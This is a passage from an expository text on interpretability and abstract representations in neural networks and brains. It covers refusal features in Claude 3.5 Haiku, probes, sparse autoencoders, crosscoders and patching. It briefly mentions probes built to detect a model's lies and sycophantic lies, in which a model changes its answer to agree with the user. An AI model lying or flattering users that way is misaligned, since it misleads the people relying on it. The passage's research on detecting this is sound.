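*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model from Anthropic. The model first learned to predict many kinds of text (pretraining) and was then trained to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests (fine-tuning). Some of its features respond to particular harmful or dangerous things, such as backdoors in computer hacking, and are active mostly on the kind of text used in pretraining. More general features respond to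 many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation with an assistant. The features for particular harms help activate the general ones.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to form the concept *harmful request*. If so, the model only had to learn to refuse requests involving each kind of harm, without finding a property that all the harms share.

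If a unit with three inputs responds only when all three are active, it computes an intersection, as the strict account requires. If any two are enough, it follows the family-resemblance rule for games. If one is enough, it computes a union. Gradient descent could turn one of these into another by adjusting the unit's weights and threshold, so nothing built into a network favors intersections.

The evidence for a union in Claude is only "suggestive", as the researchers put it. Part of it is that a dictionary of the model's features, built from pretraining text alone, contained very few features for refusal. But that text may have included few requests to an assistant, so the dictionary could have missed refusal features that the model had. The researchers also estimated the connections from a more interpretable replacement for the model, which reproduces its activity imperfectly. Following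 the features through fine-tuning would be a more direct test.

The model may also have already represented something common to the different harms, such as that they injure people, and fine-tuning may have attached refusal to that. In either case, the features for particular harms could help activate the general ones. One way to tell would be to test the model on a kind of harm that never came up in fine-tuning. If *harmful request* is purely a union, nothing connects the new harm to it, and the general features should stay inactive. If they activate, the model probably represents something that the harms share.

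Refusal is an easy case, because roughly the same response suits every harmful request. *Dangerous* is harder, because the child's three rules call for actions that have nothing obvious in common except that each prevents an injury. Sotala's situations are similar, because they all lead to the same reward. A learner that groups situations by where they lead is tracking something they have in common, their likely outcome, and not just joining categories that share a response. For dangerous things, that outcome is the variable z in the looser version of the account.

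## How can one tell whether a feature is shared across contexts?

A network that treats red and blue squares alike might have one representation of *square* or a separate one for each colour, and its answers could be the same either way. Similarly, a model that refuses to help with hacking and with poisons might use one shared feature or a separate one for each topic. Researchers have several tests for whether a feature is shared, which differ a good deal in strength. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

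| Result of the test | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept | That the network encodes it in the same way in different contexts |
| A probe trained in one context works in another | That the probe reads the concept and not some other cue present in both contexts |
| The concept's direction is parallel across contexts | That the direction affects what the network does |
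| The same dictionary features are active | That these features track the concept and not certain words that go with it |
| Swapping the features' values between contexts leaves behaviour intact | That the features affect behaviour at all |
| Changing the features changes the answer on the task | That the network relies on nothing else, and how it came to have the features |

### Reading a concept from a network's activity

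A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. It computes a weighted sum of that activity, as a unit in the network does, and compares the total with a threshold. To look for squareness, a researcher records a layer's response to many squares and circles, then adjusts the probe's weights, leaving the network unchanged, until squares get high totals and circles get low ones.

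In the four-unit layer from the earlier example, which has one unit for each combination of shape and colour, this total works perfectly:

(red square) − (red circle) + (blue square) − (blue circle)

The total is 1 for both squares and −1 for both circles, although the layer represents the two kinds of square separately. With different signs, the total would group the red square with the blue circle, which neither task needs. Bernardi and colleagues point out that if each condition produces its own random pattern in enough cells, a probe can read any division of the conditions into two groups. So we learn little about how the network organises a concept by showing that a probe can read it.

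Testing the probe in a context it was not trained on is more informative. Bernardi and colleagues use this as their test of abstraction, and they call the probe's accuracy in the new context its cross-condition generalisation performance. The four-unit layer fails this test.

A probe that works in a new context may still be relying on the wrong cue. *Rift* (2026) describes probes trained to distinguish a small language model's lies from its honest answers. The questions covered geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each. A probe trained on any one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers in the other two. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template instead of deception. Testing in a new context only rules out cues that differ between the contexts, so a better test would also have changed the format of the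 lies.

The way a probe fails in a new context can also help show what it detects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained to separate true from false statements that didn't contain the word "not". In some early layers, the probes were almost always right on such statements and almost always wrong on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The early layers may therefore encode something other than truth, such as whether the things in a sentence go together. A probe that detected this would score "Paris is not in France" as true, because Paris and France go together.

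### Measuring whether directions are parallel

The *parallelism score* measures how similar a concept's directions are in different contexts. For each context, one takes the average activity for inputs that have the property and subtracts the average for inputs that lack it. For shape, this gives one step for red pictures and one for blue:

Δred = mean(red square) − mean(red circle)

Δblue = mean(blue square) − mean(blue circle)

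The score is the cosine of the angle between the two steps:

PS = (Δred · Δblue) / (|Δred| × |Δblue|)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The bars mean the length of a step. The score is 1 if the steps point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With more than two contexts, researchers average the score over all pairs of contexts.

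Suppose a layer with two units has these average responses:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue | (2, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both steps from circle to square are (2, 0), so the score is (2 × 2 + 0 × 0) / (2 × 2) = 1. In the four-unit layer, where the four average responses are at right angles to one another, the steps are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Every product in the numerator is 0, so the score is 0. The probe above still reads shape from this layer without error. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026) note in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* that a network does not need a high score to perform its task well.

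A high parallelism score and successful transfer usually go together, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose a probe trained on red pictures classifies anything above 1 on the first unit as a square. If the blue averages were (12, −1) and (10, −1), the score would still be 1, but the probe would classify every blue picture as a square. A probe can also transfer well when the directions are far from parallel. If they are 60 degrees apart, the score is only 0.5, but moving along one direction still moves half as far along the other. This may be enough if the responses within each group are similar.

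Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, found a similar case. Their models had to answer "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words, and were told after each answer how much money it had earned. Occasionally, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A model that got one word wrong could infer that the rules had changed and switch its answers for the other three. In some sessions the models did this, and in others they relearned the words one at a time.

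| Measurement of which rules applied | Model inferred the change | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| Probe's accuracy on words it was not trained on | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| Parallelism score | 0.495 | 0.407 |

All three measures were higher when the model made the inference. The parallelism score shows that the direction of each rule still differed appreciably from word to word, which a researcher who had measured only transfer might have missed.

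### Is there one direction for truth?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. They used seven question sets, covering subjects including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar sets, such as two on general knowledge, but usually did much worse on the others. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The researchers concluded that the models have no universal direction for truth.

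Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that neither result rules out a shared truth feature. They tested definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data, including sycophantic lies, did well on every kind.

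They also argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare probes. A layer may have thousands of units, but its activity varies mostly along a few directions. Weights in the other directions hardly affect a probe's verdicts, though they count fully towards the cosine. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3), and the third unit almost never changes. Their cosine is −0.8, but they agree on nearly every input. Ying and colleagues correct for this with Σ, a table of how much the units vary and how far they vary together:

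cosΣ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

If the first unit in the example has a variance of 1 and the third has a variance of 0.0001, the corrected cosine is about 0.998. In their data, the corrected cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The correction is convincing, but the single probe for all kinds of truth is weaker evidence than it seems. In the four-unit layer, a probe trained on red pictures has the weights (1, −1, 0, 0), and one trained on blue pictures has (0, 0, 1, −1). Adding them gives (1, −1, 1, −1), which reads shape in both colours even though the layer has no common direction for it. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that, in real models, adding the probes for separate tasks worked about as well as training one probe on all of them. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions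 may be combinations of specific ones. To show that a direction is shared, one has to test the probe on a kind of truth it wasn't trained on. When Azizian and colleagues did this with their seven sets, leaving out one at a time, accuracy dropped substantially.

### Comparing distances instead of directions

Directions can only be compared within one space, so there is no angle between directions in two networks with different numbers of units. *Representational similarity analysis* avoids this problem by comparing distances instead. The researcher gives both networks the same inputs and, for each network, makes a table of the distance between its responses to each pair of inputs. The correlation between the two tables measures how similar the networks are.

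Here are the squared distances for the coloured shapes:

| Pair of pictures | Two-unit layer | Four-unit layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 4 | 2 |
| Same shape, different colour | 4 | 2 |
| Different shape and colour | 8 | 2 |

In the two-unit layer, pictures that differ in both shape and colour are further apart than pictures that differ in only one. In the four-unit layer, all the pictures are equally far apart, so one can't tell from the distances which pictures share a shape or colour.

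The distances also determine the parallelism score. The product of the two steps is half of what is left when the distances for pairs with the same shape are subtracted from the distances for pairs that differ in both ways:

Δred · Δblue = ½ (8 + 8 − 4 − 4) = 4

Dividing by the lengths of the steps, 2 each, gives 1 again. For the four-unit layer, ½ (2 + 2 − 2 − 2) = 0.

A test for sharing within one network should put inputs from both contexts into a single table of distances. A network might represent shapes with its first two units in one task and with two other units in another. Separate tables for the two tasks could then be identical, even though the tasks have no unit or direction in common. Only the distances between inputs from different tasks would reveal that nothing is shared.

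### Looking for the same features with a sparse autoencoder

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a large dictionary of features from the network's activity and describes each pattern as a combination of a few of them. If x is the activity of a layer, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line gives a value for every feature. E contains weights, b contains thresholds, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that most features are inactive. The second line rebuilds the activity by adding up the active features' directions, which are the columns of D, in proportion to their values. The constant c is the same for every input. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

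|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second is a penalty on active features. A larger λ makes the descriptions sparser. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest values. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

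One can then list the features that are active in each of two contexts and calculate how much the lists overlap. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. In Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, the overlap between an English sentence and a differently worded Russian version of it averaged 0.39 across layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activates 15 features, an overlap of 0.39 means about eight shared features, and 0.13 means about three or four. The English and Russian sentences differed in language, alphabet and wording, so their higher overlap is good evidence that some features respond to meaning.

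Low overlap is harder to interpret, because the penalty can split a shared concept into separate features. In the two-unit layer above, the red square is at (2, 1). If the dictionary has one feature for *square* and another for *red*, their values are 2 and 1, and the penalty is 3λ. A single feature pointing straight at the red square would have a value of √5, for a penalty of about 2.24λ. So a dictionary with enough features will tend to have separate ones for red squares and blue squares. The two pictures would then share no active features, even though the parallelism score for shape is 1. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a similar problem in language models, where a feature for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a feature for that word.

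### Features that track words instead of reasoning

Features can also seem more abstract than they are. Researchers have often looked for "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 22 combinations of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature into the web text. This alone raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

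Those percentages include features that responded only slightly. The researchers also used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. Gemini wrote passages that imitated what each feature seemed to detect but contained no reasoning, and it reworded the reasoning that had activated the feature most. None of the features passed this test. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

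Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty is partly why a feature can capture a common word instead of the reasoning around it. Suppose all reasoning texts contain the word "wait", which adds 1 to the activity in one direction. The rest of what makes them reasoning varies from text to text and adds 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. The two parts are equally large, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If the directions are at right angles and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.4, the best sparse description reduces every value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero, so "wait" keeps a value of 0.8 and the rest disappears.

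The study shows that a large difference in activity between two kinds of text is poor evidence for an abstract feature. Language models may still have an abstract representation of reasoning. The researchers accept that it could be spread over many features, and their theory gives a reason to expect this. Their test was also demanding, since a few successful counterexamples in each direction were enough to count against a feature. The harmful-request features in Claude need the same kind of check, using harmless text that sounds like a request for something dangerous.

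### Labels that hold in some languages and fail in others

Researchers cannot inspect every feature in a large dictionary, so they usually have a language model read the texts that activate each feature most and write a short label for it. Karne tested whether these labels hold when the same meaning appears in a different form. The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, with rewordings that native speakers checked. Serbian was especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one to the other without changing any words.

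Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described a topic. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" should respond to a sentence about a Polish skier in any language. The table shows how often the selected features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
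|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features failed to respond to Serbian about four times as often as to reworded English. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Karne had chosen features that responded to English and Russian. The comparison between Serbian in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets doesn't have this problem. The two versions have the same words and meaning, but the features failed to respond to the Cyrillic one 1.35 times as often. For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature responded to the skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

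Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four forms in the model's training data, which would explain the pattern. The result doesn't show that the model failed to understand the Cyrillic sentences, since a related feature may have become active instead. But a researcher relying on the label would not have known it was less accurate for some kinds of text.

### Dictionaries that disagree

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model activity, in the same order, but with different starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its most suitable partner in the other, and counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the direction that represents it. Only 42% of features matched for a small language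 model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Many of the unmatched features still had a clear interpretation, so a single autoencoder probably misses some features that another would find.

The share of features that match between two training runs depends on the size of the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it was 91.8% for dictionaries of 512 features and 54.5% for dictionaries of 32,768. One possible reason is that a small dictionary has to use general features, while a large one can divide them up in many ways, as in the split between red squares and blue squares.

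In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear from one run to the next contribute most to rebuilding a model's activity and preserving its predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to superficial properties of the text. Even these may reflect something real, because if a concept occupies a plane instead of a single direction, two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. Others have tried to make training more consistent, for example by penalising large weights, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes.

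If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, researchers can still use a dictionary to look for shared features, but should repeat the analysis with several dictionaries. A feature that is active in both contexts in only one dictionary is weak evidence of sharing. Comparing the whole plane or larger space that a group of features covers would be safer.

### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* avoids matching separate dictionaries by learning one dictionary for several sets of activity at once. These can come from different layers, different models, or the same model at different points in training. For L sets of activity, the formulas are

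z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_Lx_L + b)

x̂ᵢ = Dᵢz + cᵢ

Each feature has a single value in z but a separate direction in each Dᵢ. Researchers usually look for sharing by comparing the lengths of these directions. If a feature's direction is long for one model and close to zero for another, only the first model seems to have the feature.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) show in *fmxcoders* that the lengths of a feature's directions can be misleading. In crosscoders trained on eight layers, the average feature had directions of similar length in nearly all of them. But when the researchers set each layer's activity to zero in turn and measured the feature's value, they found that the average feature depended on only about two layers. They reduced the problem by hiding random layers from the crosscoder during training, so that it had to recognise a feature from the remaining ones, and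 by making the layers use related weights.

A joint dictionary can also make features agree across models because of how it is built. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary for four language models and compared it with an earlier method, SPARC. Feature values agreed more closely across models with SPARC when the active features were selected jointly for all four models, but more closely with the new method when they were selected separately for each model. Joint selection had made the features active in every model, whether or not each model would have activated them by itself. A test for sharing must therefore let features activate independently in each context.

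### Swapping activity between contexts

The tests described so far only observe a network, while *activation patching* changes its activity. The researcher runs the network on input A and saves the activity of one layer, then runs it on input B and replaces part of that layer's activity with the corresponding part saved from A. The rest of the network runs as usual, so any change in the output must come from the replacement.

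Copying the whole layer would copy everything about A, so to test a single concept, one copies only the component along its direction. If d is that direction, with length 1, the new activity is

new = B + (d · A − d · B) d

In the two-unit layer, the direction for shape is (1, 0). Copying the shape of a red square, (2, 1), into a blue circle, (0, −1), gives (2, −1), the layer's response to a blue square. In the four-unit layer, the direction for shape learned from red pictures is (1, −1, 0, 0), scaled to length 1. Copying the red square's shape along this direction changes the blue circle from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (½, −½, 0, 1), which no picture produces. The total used to read shape is then 0, which indicates neither a square nor a circle.

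Researchers can test whether a feature is shared across contexts by swapping its values between inputs. If the value for *square* from a picture of a red square can replace the value from a picture of a blue square without changing the answer, the two values seem to be interchangeable. Researchers can run the same test on, say, the value for *small* in an English and a French prompt. But the answer would also stay the same if the network ignored the feature, so they also have to swap in the value for *circle* and check that the answer changes to match.

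A feature that a probe can read may fail this second test. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activity of a Llama model as it answered factual questions. Most directions for a specific kind of truth raised the likelihood of correct answers relative to wrong ones, by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Factual questions may be an unfair test of a direction that also covers sycophantic lies, but the result shows that the most general direction isn't always the one that matters for a task. A model could likewise have an abstract pattern for *antonym* and still answer most antonym questions with a less general one.

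Zeng and Wang trained models to make the directions in the reversing task more parallel, but not to predict the answers. The share of sessions in which the models inferred a change of rules rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. This is stronger evidence that parallel directions help than a correlation would be. However, the training required grouping the activity by rule, response and outcome, so the models may have learned something else about the task from it.

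Interventions can also test more elaborate explanations, such as those of how features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) mapped these effects in a replacement model like the one used in the research on harmful requests in Claude. The replacement might reach the same answer as the original model in a different way, so the researchers changed features in the original and checked whether the effects matched their predictions. They generally did, with some exceptions.

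### What a direct test of the shared-content account would need

Even a feature that passes all these tests could have formed in several ways. To test the shared-content account, researchers would need to know what the tasks have in common and watch the feature form.

Two studies come close to parts of this design. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed brain cells in monkeys that learned to tell two contexts apart by colour. At first, cells that distinguished the contexts with one pair of colours tended not to do so with another pair (a correlation of −0.15, which could be chance). By the end of learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a probe trained on one pair worked on the other. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) describes small language models trained from scratch on invented facts in two languages, so the researchers knew exactly what was in each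 model's training data. One model answered perfectly within each language, but across languages it was perfect only for some kinds of fact, such as years but not cities, a difference that its performance on the training tasks would not have revealed.

A direct test could use objects with eight properties, *a* to *h*, all equally common. Each task would be to decide whether an object has two particular properties.

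| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that overlap | *a* and *b* | *a* and *c* | *a* and *d* | *e* and *f* | *a* and *e* |
| Tasks that do not | *a* and *b* | *g* and *c* | *h* and *d* | *e* and *f* | *a* and *e* |

The inputs should mix the properties together, because a network that received *a* as a separate input would have the concept from the start. Researchers would then train several networks on each set of four tasks, save copies throughout training, and measure in each copy whether *a* has the same direction in all the tasks. The strict version of the account predicts that the networks with overlapping tasks will represent "*a* and *b*" before *a* alone, while the looser version allows either order. If concepts depend only on how often properties occur, those networks should represent *a*, *g* and *h* equally well, even though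 none of their tasks use *g* or *h*. To test that account fairly, some networks should also learn to predict parts of their input.

The most revealing objects would be those that have *a* but not *b*, *c* or *d*. Like the cliff edge in the child's case, they belong to none of the three categories that involve the shared property. For these objects, the correct answer to each of the first three tasks is "no", as it is for objects without *a*, so a network that had learned only what it needs to answer correctly could treat the two kinds of object alike.

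For the held-out task, the researchers would freeze the networks and train only a new output on a few examples. If the overlapping tasks produced a general concept of *a*, the networks trained on them should learn the held-out task faster than the others. Removing the direction for *a* should remove most of that advantage, while removing a direction of similar size for another property, such as *b*, should not.

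## Does training on many tasks make a network's representations abstract?

The question came out of experiments on monkeys. Bernardi and colleagues showed a monkey one of four patterns while it held down a button. The monkey had to release the button for two of the patterns and keep holding it for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, all the correct responses reversed without warning. Once a monkey discovered the change for one pattern, it usually got the others right the first time it saw them again. It had apparently inferred that a different set of rules applied.

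The researchers recorded from 1,378 cells in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Four patterns under two sets of rules make eight kinds of trial, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. A classifier could read most of these divisions from the cells' activity, but very few were abstract, meaning that a classifier trained on some kinds of trial also worked on others. Just before a pattern appeared, the clearest abstract representations were of which rules applied and whether the previous trial had brought a reward. The prefrontal areas also represented the monkey's previous response abstractly. A monkey could use all three pieces of information to work out whether the rules had changed.

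The abstract format may also matter for behaviour. When monkeys made mistakes, a classifier could still decode the current rules about as well as usual, but it transferred less well between kinds of trial. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference behavior* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar format in neurosurgical patients. But the monkey recordings began only after the animals had mastered the task, so they could not show how the format arose.

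To explore one way abstract representations might arise, Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. A classifier could use the last hidden layer to recover all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups, but only the two splits the network was trained to report were abstract. A 1 and a 3 don't look alike, so the tasks must have brought their representations together. But each task required the network to report one variable directly, whereas the shared-content account concerns variables that several tasks depend on, even if no task requires the network to report them.

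### Recovering five hidden variables

Johnston and Fusi came closer to this situation. Every object in their simulation had five hidden properties, each of them a number. One can think of a fruit's colour, size, firmness, weight and smell. Each task was a yes-or-no question that weighted the properties at random:

yes if a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ + a₅x₅ > 0

The tasks are like different decisions about the same fruit, such as whether to eat it now or store it. One might depend mostly on firmness and a little on colour, and another mostly on smell.

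The five numbers are already an abstract representation, so Johnston and Fusi scrambled them before giving them to the network. They trained a separate network to spread the numbers over 500 units in as many dimensions as possible without losing information. Each object then activated only about 4% of the units, and most units responded to particular combinations of properties. The result was a larger version of the four-unit layer for coloured shapes. A classifier that learned to read a property from half of the possible objects did much worse on the other half.

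The main network received these scrambled patterns and learned to answer all its tasks from a final hidden layer of 50 units. Johnston and Fusi then trained a classifier on that layer to answer a new question about half of the objects, and tested it on the other half. They also fitted a formula to estimate the properties' values in one half and tested it on the other. The second test is stricter, because a representation can keep objects on the correct side of a boundary while distorting the distances between them.

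When the network trained on one task, its hidden layer kept little more than the answer, so its activity varied along a single dimension. With two tasks, it varied along two. Scores on both tests levelled off near their maximum once there were more tasks than properties. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time with eight tasks. With nine, the formula accounted for over 80% of the variation in the properties, even though the training tasks supplied only yes-or-no answers, never a property's value.

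If the strict version of the shared-content account were right, training on more tasks would have left the network representing less information. Instead, its representation grew richer until it included all five variables, which were all the tasks could reveal. This result fits the looser version of the account.

The result also held up when Johnston and Fusi made the training less tidy.

| Training | Tasks needed for 90% accuracy on new questions | Tasks needed to explain 80% of the variation in values |
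|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Lopsided tasks, with many more of one answer than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task covers only half of the objects | 14 | 14 |
| Each object comes with the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

The third row is the most like ordinary life. No single task covered everything, so the network had to combine partial information from several. A child likewise learns what tastes bad only from things that fit in the mouth, and what burns only from things within reach.

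Animals are also rarely shown the correct answer. In another version, the network received a reward for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one, while a second set of networks learned to predict the reward and guided its training. The network learned the tasks less reliably, but its representation still became fully abstract with about ten tasks. Results were similar for networks trained on pictures of chairs and simple shapes, where the tasks depended on position and either size or rotation. The representation was only partly abstract for types of chair that had not appeared in training.

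### Why the tasks pull the network towards the same variables

Suppose the weights of two tasks, drawn as arrows in the five-dimensional space of properties, are 60 degrees apart. The tasks then have the same answer for two thirds of all objects, which makes the correlation between their answers 1/3. For any angle θ, the correlation is

1 − θ / 90°

When the angle is close to 90 degrees, as it usually is for random arrows in a space with many dimensions, this is roughly 0.64 × cos θ, where cos θ is the correlation between the two weighted sums before the network turns them into yes or no. So the answers vary together in nearly the same pattern as the sums. Because fifteen sums of the same five numbers can vary in only five dimensions, the fifteen sets of answers also vary mostly in five dimensions.

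Gradient descent strengthens whatever part of the hidden activity helps produce the answers. That part has one dimension per task when there are fewer than five tasks, and about five dimensions when there are five or more. It comes to dominate the layer's activity, even though the scrambled input already contained enough information to answer every question without being reorganised.

Johnston and Fusi tested this explanation by removing what the tasks had in common. They divided the range of each of the five properties into two or three parts, creating a grid of 32 or 243 boxes. For each task, they randomly assigned every box to "yes" or "no", so the answers to one task were almost useless for predicting the answers to another. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract representation of the properties, and they did worse as the number of boxes increased.

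The inputs were of the same kind in both experiments, so their statistics alone did not produce an abstract representation. This is some evidence against the rival account that tasks play no essential part. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that such representations are difficult, if not impossible, to learn from unlabelled data alone. But training did not require the networks in either experiment to model their inputs, so the comparison does not fairly test a learner that learns by predicting what it will encounter.

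The shared-content account had trouble explaining how a learner could bring the right tasks together. Johnston and Fusi trained networks on 15 ordinary tasks and more than 45 grid tasks at once, without indicating which were which. The representation became somewhat less abstract but was still strongly abstract. The ordinary tasks all strengthened the same five dimensions, while each grid task needed its own small addition. A learner may therefore not have to sort its tasks in advance, because tasks that share variables reinforce one another.

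In some versions, the input was so tangled that a classifier could not read the properties well even after training on the whole range of objects. The network still answered new questions about unfamiliar objects, but with the most tangled inputs it could not recover the properties' values at all. Johnston and Fusi suggest that a learner may first have to spread its inputs over many dimensions, so that different objects are easy to separate, before it can compress them into a few.

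### A proof that the cheapest solution is abstract

The argument about dimensions is approximate, and Wang and colleagues have since proved an exact result for a simpler case. Their network has one hidden layer, and training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

Σ |y − W₂ φ(W₁x + b)|² + λ₁ (|W₁|² + |b|²) + λ₂ |W₂|²

Here x is an input and y is the list of correct answers, each +1 or −1. W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer, b contains that layer's thresholds, and W₂ contains the weights out of that layer. The function φ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss adds up the errors over all the inputs. The other parts penalize the square of every weight, which researchers often do to stop weights from growing large.

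Under several assumptions, the theorem guarantees that every global minimum of the loss, meaning every choice of weights with the lowest possible loss, has a parallelism score of exactly 1. The correct answers must be the hidden variables themselves, such as shape for one task and colour for another, and every combination of the variables must be equally common. The input patterns must be at right angles to one another, or resemble one another mainly in ways that match the answers. The hidden layer must have at least two units per variable, and the penalties must be small.

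The coloured shapes show why. A hidden layer could have one unit for each combination, such as "red square", or one for each value of a property ("square", "circle", "red" and "blue"). Either layer can produce the right answers, but the penalties differ. The figures below are for the version of each layer with the lowest penalty, assuming that every picture has its own input unit, the answers are exactly right, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1.

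| | Two properties | Five properties |
|---|---|---|
| Units for combinations | 4 | 32 |
| Their total penalty | 10.1 | 141 |
| Units for single values | 4 | 10 |
| Their total penalty | 8.8 | 57 |

A unit for red squares has to contribute to the answers about both shape and colour, so it needs two outgoing weights, while a unit for squares needs only one. The unit for squares needs larger incoming weights because it has to respond to twice as many pictures, but this increase is smaller than the reduction in outgoing weights. With five properties, each of the 32 combination units needs five outgoing weights, and the difference is much larger.

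The theorem covers every possible setting of the weights, not only the two designs compared above. Wang and colleagues proved it by describing the network through the distribution of its units' responses instead of through individual weights. In that form the loss has a single basin, so any solution at the bottom is a global minimum. In the best solutions, units respond to single values, as in the better of those two designs. With some other functions in place of φ, units respond to mixtures of properties, as most brain cells do, but the directions are still parallel.

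At these minima, all inputs with the same answers produce the same hidden activity. If the tasks depend only on shape and colour, the hidden activity discards size, so a large red square and a small one become indistinguishable. This does not always happen in practice, since the network that classified digits kept enough information to tell all eight apart.

The theorem is less useful for explaining how a learner finds what its tasks have in common. Its two tasks share inputs, but one depends only on shape and the other only on colour. It therefore explains why a network would keep two variables separate when its training provides labels for both. A child learning what not to eat or touch gets no separate label for whether each thing is dangerous. Johnston and Fusi's random mixtures are a better model of that situation, but only the approximate argument applies to them.

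Natural learning also violates the other assumptions. Properties tend to occur together, as redness and ripeness do in many fruits. Photographs differ in lighting and background, and the guarantee fails when such irrelevant variation in the input is larger than the relevant variation. For networks with more than one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues show only that the abstract solution is a local minimum, which means that no small change to the weights improves on it, though a very different set of weights might.

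Representations can become abstract even when these assumptions don't hold. The digits were images of real handwriting, not neat patterns at right angles, yet the representations of "odd" and "large" became abstract.

### Do abstract representations help with new tasks?

In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) gave people and networks instructions that combined a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. For example, "both", "red" and "left index finger" meant checking whether both stimuli were red and responding with that finger. Four rules of each kind make 64 combinations. After practising four of these, people averaged 84% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 88% on the practised ones and the 25% expected from guessing.

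Brain scans taken during the task showed some parallel structure. In the regions where the parallelism score was clearly above chance, it averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. These values are far below 1, although noise in the scans lowers the score.

Networks that had also practised four combinations, chosen at random for each network, got only 29% of the new ones right. Ito and colleagues then gave other networks some preparation to stand in for what adults already know.

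| Preparation | Accuracy on full tasks, with no practice | Accuracy on new combinations after practising four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules | 32% | 58% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | 87% |

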